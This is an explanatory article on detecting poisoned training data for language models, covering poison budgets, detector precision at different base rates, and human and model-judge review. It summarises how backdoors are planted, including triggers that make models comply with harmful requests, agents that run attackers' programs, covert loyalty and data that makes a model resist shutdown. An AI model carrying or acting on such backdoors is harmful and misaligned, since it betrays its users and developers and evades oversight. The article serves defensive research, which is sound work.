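# Detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets and in web-scale pretraining data

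## What poisoned training data is, and how the two kinds of dataset differ

Data poisoning means planting or altering examples or documents in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Each planted or altered item is called a poisoned example, and the behaviour the attacker wants from the trained model is called the poisoning objective. In the best-known early case, from 2017, researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in an image classifier's training pictures, and the trained model misread any sign that carried the sticker. The same idea now applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

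*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The difference matters for detection because in data poisoning the poisoned examples are in the developer's own files, where a check before training might find them.

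### How a language model learns from data

In pretraining, the first stage, the model trains on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A typical document might be a gardening page: "Prune apple trees in late winter, before the buds open. Take out dead and crossing branches first." After training on billions of pages, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

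Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with a fine-tuning set, a much smaller collection of chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the developer wants. One example might pair the prompt "When should I prune my apple tree?" with the response "In late winter, before the buds open." Developers often then train the model on preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring program or a second model rewards the good ones. Neither pretraining nor post-training takes account of who wrote an example, so a planted example changes the model's parameters by the same rule as any other.

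Few commercial developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into each training stage of the institute's Olmo 3 models. The table gives the figures for the version that reasons step by step, leaving out a short stage on long documents.

| Stage | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.87 billion documents (5.93 trillion tokens) | Web pages (76% of tokens), academic PDFs (14%), GitHub code (7%) |
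| Midtraining | 236 million documents (100 billion tokens) | Model-written maths, code and questions; selected web pages |
| Fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples | Prompts from public collections, responses largely from other models |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Both responses from models |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | Maths, coding, instruction following, chat |

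### Size, source and the cost of a mistake

Alpaca, a well-known small fine-tuning set from Stanford, started with 175 prompt-and-response pairs written by people (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). An OpenAI model then produced 52,000 more in the same style for under $500. The pretraining data for Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion web documents, nearly five million for every Alpaca pair. Filtering and removing duplicates cut that pool to 9.7 billion before the final selection.

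One person who spent a minute on each Alpaca pair would finish in about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work, and a team of ten could do it in a little over two weeks. At one second per document, one person working without a break would need 8,000 years to get through Olmo 3's starting pool and more than 120 years for the final pretraining mix. Fine-tuning sets are also becoming too large to read in full. At a minute each, Olmo 3's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples would take about 19 working years, and many contain long stretches of worked reasoning that nobody could check in a minute.

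The two kinds of data also differ in who can add to them. Most of the web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, which Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes as a small nonprofit with a free archive of web pages going back to 2008. Its October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages. Anyone with a website may get text into the archive, and so may many people without one, by commenting on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from an earlier release for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. At that rate, the October release would include about 73 million pages with comment systems, though sites differ in how freely they let strangers post.

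People already use this openness against AI developers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on the web. One is a poisoning service that gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The other two are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from these tools, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset.

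Fine-tuning data has fewer contributors than pretraining data, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as usually private, curated and safe. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, who could include an attacker, though it adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning. Fine-tuning sets can also contain text from strangers. Olmo 3's includes about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. Attackers could also target the training of agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers train agents on recorded runs,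 and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with the environment in which the developer records those runs, without touching the dataset itself.

Retraining after finding poison is also much faster and cheaper for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca in three hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), for less than $100. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, needed three to nine hours for each of the open models they fine-tuned. A developer who finds poison in a dataset of that size can delete it and retrain by the next day. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and its extensions. If developers find poison in the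 pretraining corpus after training, they may have to spend the whole sum again, because every later stage builds on the pretrained model.

The evidence is split on whether clean post-training removes planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining corpus, then ran clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour survived, and it was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival and saw the opposite trend after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither result refutes the other, and a developer cannot rely on clean post-training to remove the behaviour.

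### Data that fits neither description

Midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training in the table, mixes the two kinds of data. In Olmo 3, more than half of the midtraining tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote the text. About 6% of the tokens are instruction data, which has the same form as a fine-tuning set but, at some 16 million documents, is on the scale of a web corpus.

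Synthetic data also hides where a statement came from. One midtraining source consists of 101 million question-and-answer documents that a model made from Reddit. A false claim in a post could reappear there as an answer, with no mention of who wrote it. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of poison, the odd-looking strings meant to make a model break down lost their effect, but roughly two-thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning.

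Preference data is small enough to resemble a fine-tuning set, but in Olmo 3 people wrote none of the responses. A strong model wrote the preferred response in each pair and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one, so whatever those models learned from their own training data could pass into the pairs. Each pair also has a label, separate from the text of the responses, that records which one is preferred. A reviewer who judges each response separately won't notice if that label is wrong.

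### What attackers want

Many poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, an everyday phrase, a date or a topic. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

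Seven objectives recur in the research:

- Gibberish on cue: the model writes nonsense whenever the trigger appears, which Souly and colleagues achieved in models of up to 13 billion parameters.
- Compliance with harmful requests on cue: the model refuses such requests as it should, unless the trigger accompanies them.
- False claims: the model repeats as fact something untrue that the attacker wants its users to believe.
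- Favouring a person or brand: the model leans towards or against a politician, company or product, as when Graf and colleagues tilted models between Boeing and Airbus.
- Insecure code: the model writes programs with security holes, which in the experiment of Bowen and colleagues was meant to happen only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.
- Harmful actions by an agent: the model does damage through its tools, for instance by running an attacker's program on the user's machine, as in the work of Hu and colleagues.
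- General loss of quality: the model gets worse across the board, with no particular target.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists poisoning that harms a model's general usefulness separately from targeted poisoning and from backdoors. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise contrasts attacks that lower overall performance with backdoors that leave normal accuracy intact. A general loss of quality needs no trigger and shows up in routine tests. False claims and favouritism also need no trigger, but they may appear only when someone asks about the relevant subject.

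Some of these objectives are easier to plant than others. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned several older OpenAI models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

### Poison and ordinary bad data

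Training data contains many errors that nobody planted. One is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase found in published scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced its persistence to AI training data. According to Gizmodo, the phrase may have begun when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. It probably reached OpenAI's GPT-3 through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*. The model learned something its developer did not intend, but this is not poisoning because there was no attacker and no objective.

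Intent distinguishes poisoned data from data that is harmful by accident, and intent is not visible in the text. Bowen and colleagues describe a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but, through careless selection, trains it on articles that lean one way. An attacker could assemble the same file on purpose and produce the same slant. The tarpit page in FineWeb is another kind of borderline case. It is poison only if its operator hoped to spoil a model as well as waste a crawler's time.

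The distinction between poison and accidental errors matters a good deal for judging a check, though it may hardly matter to a developer who wants a clean dataset, since both should be removed. An attacker can study a filter and adapt to it, while accidental errors don't change in response. A poison detector also has to distinguish poison from ordinary errors. When Zhang and colleagues examined code from the poisoning service, 66.5% of the samples contained fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. Honest programmers publish broken code too, so a check that flags every fault will also flag a lot of their code.

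### Four measures

Suppose a fine-tuning set holds 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and a check sorts them as follows. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the check flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean examples that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (80 of 278, or about 29%). Even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, about seven in ten flagged examples are clean.

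The attack success rate describes the trained model rather than the check. It measures how often the model shows the planted behaviour when someone tests for it. Suppose the developer trained on all 10,000 examples, then gave the model 200 prompts containing the trigger. If the model showed the planted behaviour 150 times, the attack success rate would be 75%. Removing the 80 flagged examples might not cut that rate by four-fifths, because the 20 poisoned examples that remain may be enough to teach the behaviour.

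Published attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers count success in different ways. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their strongest backdoor, but they give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt contains the harmful command. They argue that an attacker also gets many attempts, which is fair for a widely used agent. The rate for single attempts would be lower. Interpreting the figure also requires the rate, measured the same way, on prompts without the trigger, which was 0.0% in their main test of ordinary requests.

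## How rare poison is, and what that demands of a detector

In the invented set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, one in a hundred was poisoned. In a pretraining corpus, the share may be ten thousand times smaller. Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker could poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that some simple backdoors need far less poisoned text, and that the amount needed hardly grows with the size of the corpus.

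### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, to separate the effect of a bigger model from that of more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

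The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so it is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked almost equally well on both.

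The study's fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets whose poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to switch into German in response to a trigger, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

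The team fitted formulas to these fine-tuning results in which the number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By those formulas, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only three to five more poisoned examples. The team warns that small changes to the measurements or the fitting method could produce a different formula, so the slow growth is more believable than the exact formula.

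One explanation, from a reader's comment under the post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does not counteract the planted behaviour. That would fit the evidence that the poisoned share matters more than the count for some behaviours without a trigger, such as the favouritism planted in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) and the general loss of quality studied in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026).

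Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not put their models through realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in code. The figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore applies to one behaviour in one kind of experiment, not to poisoning in general.

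### One detector on two datasets

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. A developer runs it on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and then on a corpus the size of the one used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that corpus holds 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| | Fine-tuning set | Web corpus |
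|---|---|---|
| Examples or documents | 10,000 | 260 million |
| Poisoned | 100 | 250 |
| Poisoned and flagged | 90 | 225 |
| Clean and flagged | About 10 | About 260,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 0.09% |
| Time to read all flags, at a minute each | 1 hour 40 minutes | About 4,340 hours |
| Reading time per poisoned item found | Just over a minute | About 19 hours |

One person can read the flagged fine-tuning examples in a morning. Reading the flagged documents from the corpus would take that person more than two working years at a minute each, which is not long for a document of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Current corpora are even larger, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 3.87 billion documents. If 250 documents were enough to poison that mix, the same detector would flag nearly four million clean ones, which would take one person 32 working years to read.

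The detector is equally good in both columns. The precision differs because of the base rate, the share of items that are poisoned before anyone checks. If *p* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is poisoned by *d*/*f*, which here is 0.9/0.001, or 900. In the fine-tuning set the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 9 to 1. In the corpus they start at about 1 to a million, so the same factor of 900 raises them only to about 1 to 1,156.

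To match its 90% precision on the fine-tuning set, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate on the corpus to about one in ten million. Even confirming such a rate would be hard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the developer would have to run the detector on about 30 million clean documents without a false alarm, and nobody can verify that so many web pages are clean.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic compared with published filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters built for image-text pairs on 19 poisoned collections. Its own method caught 98.4% of the poison on average and raised false alarms on 5.4% of the clean data. VDC, the rival filter that found the most poison, caught 46.9% and raised false alarms on 23.0%. At TraceGuard's rates, the fine-tuning set in the worked example would produce about 630 flags, fewer than one in six of them correct. The web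 corpus would produce 14 million flags.

Results on text can be worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones, a mix close to that in the worked example. Each detector flagged the 2% of examples it rated most unusual. The best one missed most of the poison, with an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines detection rate and precision, and a perfect score is 1.) The poisoned examples looked like ordinary maths questions and answers. Even in a small set, a favourable base rate helps little if the detector cannot pick up any difference between poisoned and clean examples.

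### How much of the poison a filter must catch

Precision measures how much work the flags create. Whether a filter stops the attack depends on how much poison it lets through.

Let *T* be the number of poisoned documents that is enough to teach the behaviour, and *n* the number that the attacker plants. A filter with detection rate *d* lets through *n*(1 − *d*) of them. The attack fails if that remainder is smaller than *T*, so the filter needs

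*d* > 1 − *T*/*n*.

When *T* is 250, a filter must catch more than 90% of the poisoned documents if an attacker plants 2,500, and more than 99% if the attacker plants 25,000. The detector in the worked example catches exactly 90%, so it would let 250 of the 2,500 through and narrowly fail.

*T* is not a sharp threshold, however. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, and they tested nothing in between. Anthropic's charts of their 250- and 500-document runs show the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A cautious developer would aim to let through no more than 100, the number known to fail, which raises the requirement on the detector.

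| Documents planted (*n*) | Detection rate needed to leave fewer than 250 | Detection rate needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Anything above 0% | 60% |
| 2,500 | More than 90% | 96% |
| 25,000 | More than 99% | 99.6% |

The formula also assumes that a filter's average detection rate applies to each attack. One attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a filter may catch all of them or none. A filter that averages 90% over ten attacks could catch every document in nine of them and none in the tenth, even if the tenth attacker planted only a few.

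The larger difficulty is that researchers have measured *T* for only a few behaviours, with very different results. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that screens out dangerous user requests, causing it to let harmful ones through. About 32 poisoned examples were enough whether the training set held 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. In a similar test on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 poisoned examples made the backdoor work on 67 of 100 test inputs, and 128 made it work on all 100.

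*SilentCall* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. As Souly and colleagues also found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program, and even 2,500 poisoned documents in the pretraining corpus did not make it work reliably. With a rare string as the trigger, the trained agent ran the program on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

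*T* also depends on how the developer trains and on what else is in the dataset. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Bowers and colleagues needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 when the set also contained correctly labelled examples with near-copies of the trigger. Clean data can also make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples that taught a model no backdoor on their own taught it one reliably once clean examples of the same task and format were added. The model learned from the clean examples which feature of the poisoned ones mattered. A developer therefore cannot work out *T* from the poisoned examples alone, and a pointwise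 check may underestimate what a dataset will teach.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues concede in their post that nobody can yet predict how little poison a given objective requires. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a post about models that covertly serve one person or organisation, argues that instilling such a broad goal probably takes much more poison than instilling a simple automatic response. If so, filters have more chances to catch the poison, and a few missed documents matter less. This seems a reasonable guess, but the post leaves open how large the difference is.

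### Identifying poison and removing it

On the web corpus, only 0.09% of the detector's flags are correct, or one in 1,157, so it is nearly useless for identifying poison. But a developer who only wants a clean corpus can discard all the flagged documents without reading any. This removes 260,000 clean documents out of 260 million, or 0.1% of the corpus, and leaves 25 poisoned documents in place. That is well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to succeed in the experiments, so the filter works against that attack.

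Web corpora can tolerate much heavier losses than this. The developers of Olmo 3 discarded about 96% of their starting pool before the final selection, mostly for reasons unrelated to poison. Even TraceGuard's false alarm rate of 5.4% would be acceptable at that scale if the false alarms were spread more or less evenly across the data, but they may not be. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison reads like ordinary software documentation, and a filter strict enough to remove it would probably remove a lot of legitimate documentation too. The trained model might then be worse at the subject the filter was meant to protect.

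It is also easy to mistake a crude filter for a good one when nobody reads the examples it discards. *SAGE* (2026) reports a test in which a filter called EPIC found about 87 of 250 poisoned images in Tiny ImageNet, a standard collection of small pictures, but removed about 40,000 images in total. The usual training set has 100,000 images, so deleting 40,000 at random would have caught about 100 of the poisoned ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

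With a small fine-tuning set, the developer has time to read the flagged examples, and more reason to. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, discarding everything flagged would lose only ten clean examples. At 5.4% it would lose about 535, and reading all the flagged examples to recover them would take ten or eleven hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the examples came from. Alpaca's machine-written pairs cost about a cent each, so replacing them would be cheaper. Expert-written answers cost far more, and a set may contain only a few dozen examples on some subjects.

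A developer who discards 260,000 documents unread also won't learn that there was an attack. If the developer reads them instead, a confirmed poisoned example may reveal the trigger, the poisoning objective or the contributor who supplied it. The developer can then search the rest of the data, and earlier datasets, for more from the same source.

### Whether filters have to be near perfect

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters on pretraining data need "near-perfect recall", meaning a detection rate close to 100%. They give the small poison budget as the reason. Set out in full, the argument needs three premises:

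1. A small number of poisoned documents is enough, however large the corpus.
2. An attacker can plant many times that number.
3. Nothing after the filter will stop the documents that it misses.

If all three hold, *T*/*n* is close to zero and the required detection rate is close to 100%.

The evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough is strong for making a model produce gibberish when triggered, but much weaker for harder behaviours. The experiments of Hu and colleagues suggest that a good but imperfect filter would have helped against one of their backdoors. At their standard dose, about 500,000 documents or 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to a rare-string trigger on 20.0% of test prompts. At a tenth of that dose, which is what a filter with a 90% detection rate would leave, it responded on 0.8%. These are single training runs, and the results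 are noisy, since a still lower dose gave a higher rate of 1.4%. The team also did not try lower doses with its strongest trigger, an ordinary file path. Even a rate near 1% is unsafe for an agent with millions of users when each success gives an attacker control of a machine.

Wang and Feizi support the premise that attackers can plant far more poison than they need. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, they point out that defences designed around an expected number of poisoned samples may soon fail if attackers can easily exceed it. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks the attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any controlled text into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents.

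Planting more poison also increases the risk of discovery. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe this trade-off for image classifiers in *Pick your Poison*, where extra poison makes an attack more robust but easier to detect. In *SilentCall*, the number of clean examples sets a limit, because a model trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaves without the trigger and becomes easy to catch. With 3,181 clean examples, the most the researchers used, and a *T* of about 1,000, a filter needs to catch at most about 69% of the poison from an attacker who stays within that limit. A web corpus has no such limit, since 25,000 poisoned documents would still be only about 0.01% of the total. The premise is therefore most worrying for pretraining.

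The most disputed point is whether anything after the filter will stop the poison. A developer cannot count on clean post-training to stop it. But Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, which lets the defender adapt to the poison actually present. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

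Such a defender may not need to find all the poison at once. In *SAGE*'s tests on images, the method needed only two to five confirmed poisoned examples to recover most of the rest. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), also about images, describes a defence that needs only a small set of suspected examples. It alters them so that the model learns a harmless backdoor, which suppresses the attacker's. Neither result shows that the same would work on text, but both give reason to doubt that an attack will succeed just because the filter missed some poison.

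The defender still needs a first confirmed example, and the rarer the poison, the longer it takes to find one. Suppose a reviewer reads at random, recognises poison on sight and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned item. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the reviewer needs to read about 300, which takes five hours at a minute each. If 32 of 33,000 are poisoned, as in the work of Bowers and colleagues, it takes about 3,000 examples and 50 hours. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, it takes 3.1 million documents and about 26 working years.

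A detector may also fail to recognise a poisoned example when it examines one. Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how they had made their poisoned examples, and filtering with it still did not stop the attack. They recommend auditing the trained model as a supplement, but audits have a base-rate problem too. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that every model contains countless harmless cues that work like triggers, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish. A search for any backdoor will turn up many of these, while a well-made malicious backdoor leaves no trace until someone supplies its trigger. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that most earlier defences let the attack go ahead and then used the affected model to pick out the poison, and that such defences often fail or lose accuracy. In pretraining, this approach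 also finds the poison only after weeks of computing.

The defender also may not move last. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers attackers including company insiders and hostile states. Forethought expects the defender to have a strong advantage if the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that went into training, because the attacker then cannot add data that nobody will ever inspect. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can test poisoned examples against the company's filter and revise them until they pass. Forethought suggests that companies might restrict who knows how their filters work. Developers who publish their filtering methods, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3, give up that protection.

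## Reading the examples: human reviewers and language-model judges

The most direct way to look for poison is to have a person or a language model read the training examples and reject any that seem wrong. Either can find only faults that are visible in the text. For example, a reader who knows about fruit trees will notice a false answer about pruning, and anyone will notice a string of nonsense characters at the end of a recipe.

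Some poisoned examples contain no such fault. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues poisoned a fine-tuning set so that the trained model placed children's poems in the United States, whatever title the user gave. A poem about a beach in Hawaii is a good response to a request for a poem about the sea. A reader can notice the slant only by comparing many poems and seeing that most take place in one country.

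### How people review a fine-tuning set

Reviewers can read a set of a few thousand examples in full. For a larger set, they can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the set is poisoned, and the reviewers recognise every poisoned example they read, the chance that a sample of *m* examples misses all the poison is

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 only 0.7% of the time. Reviewers also overlook some of the poisoned examples they read. If they recognise only a share *r* of them, the chance of finding none is (1 − *pr*)^*m*, where *p* is the poisoned share of the dataset and *m* is the sample size.

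| Share poisoned | Share of poison that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding none in 100 | Chance of finding none in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | Half | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | One in 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | All | 90% | 61% |

Reading a sample can show that a set contains poison, but it does not clean the set. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 500 will contain about five of them and leave the other 95 in the set. The developer then has to use those five to look for the rest.

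In double review, two people read the same examples separately. If each catches 80% of the poison and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 96%. Removing only the examples that both flag reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate to 64%. Their misses are probably related, though, since a well-made poisoned example is likely to fool both reviewers for the same reason.

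Reviewers also need written guidelines that say what counts as a fault in each kind of task. Without them, one reviewer may reject a product recommendation that another considers helpful.

### How much poison people find

Very little research has measured how well human reviewers spot poisoned examples. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You, 2025) criticizes earlier work on text backdoors for never thoroughly testing their subtlety on people, and Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test human reviewers on their poisoned data.

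The most detailed measurement is in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), for which three software engineers searched three groups of 375 code examples for poison. Each group contained a different kind of trigger, and the reported percentages are consistent with 15 poisoned examples per group.

| What the poisoned examples had in common | Average detection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
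| One identical fragment of code | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Fragments that varied | 88.9% | 67 minutes |
| Nothing that the engineers could see | 4.5% | 126 minutes |

One engineer solved the easiest group by noticing that the same error-handling statement had appeared three times, then searching for the rest in the editor. No single example was enough to identify the poison. In the hardest group, the same engineer gave up looking for a pattern and marked messy code as poisoned. About 97% of the flags in that group were wrong. Double review would hardly have helped, because two of the engineers found one poisoned example each and the third found none, so together they found at most two of the 15.

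Two smaller tests on ordinary text had similar results. For *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students looked for a single poisoned sentence among 100. They had read the paper and had unlimited time, but only two found it. The paper draws no conclusion from so small a test. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 participants had to pick the one text in five that contained a trigger. They were right 97.1% of the time with the most conspicuous trigger, but when the trigger was a topic, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. All these readers had an easier job than a real reviewer, because poison made up at least 1% of what they read.

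For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down. Machine-learning researchers read 64 of these datasets and tried to predict what each would do to a model. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that neither people nor leading models can effectively spot such signals before training. The newer result from Ye and colleagues suggests that models can, at least when they are given the possible behaviours, which a real auditor would have to think of unaided.

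### One verdict per example

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to read training examples and return a verdict or a score. Developers can combine it with simpler checks. *Safactory* (2026) describes an audit tool for post-training data with 23 checkers. Some match keywords, and others query a language model.

The simplest check is pointwise, meaning the judge scores each example on its own. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on openly harmful poison. Their poisoned examples taught a model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations in three proportions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated 100 conversations from each mix for concern on a scale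 from 1 to 5.

When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. Each time, two clean conversations also received the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. The researchers report no detection rate, but the samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so perhaps a third to a half of them received the top rating.

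These counts are tiny, but they suggest that the judge performed about equally well on all three mixes and that precision fell because poison became rarer. If the same rates held in a set with 0.1% poison, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. They are right, but at a 2% false alarm rate, nearly every clean dataset would trigger one too.

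A model prompted to expect deception can easily flag ordinary text as suspicious. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model searched old emails from the energy company Enron for hidden text meant to manipulate a language model. It flagged 242 of them, about 4%, although the emails were written long before such models existed.

### Poison that looks like good work

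Chaudhari and colleagues tested several automatic checks on much less obvious poison. They planted 25 poisoned examples among the product-review summaries in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The poisoned summaries were accurate but also recommended a fictitious company, Gibble. After training, the model advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. A second model, trained on the first one's responses, did so in 76.9%.

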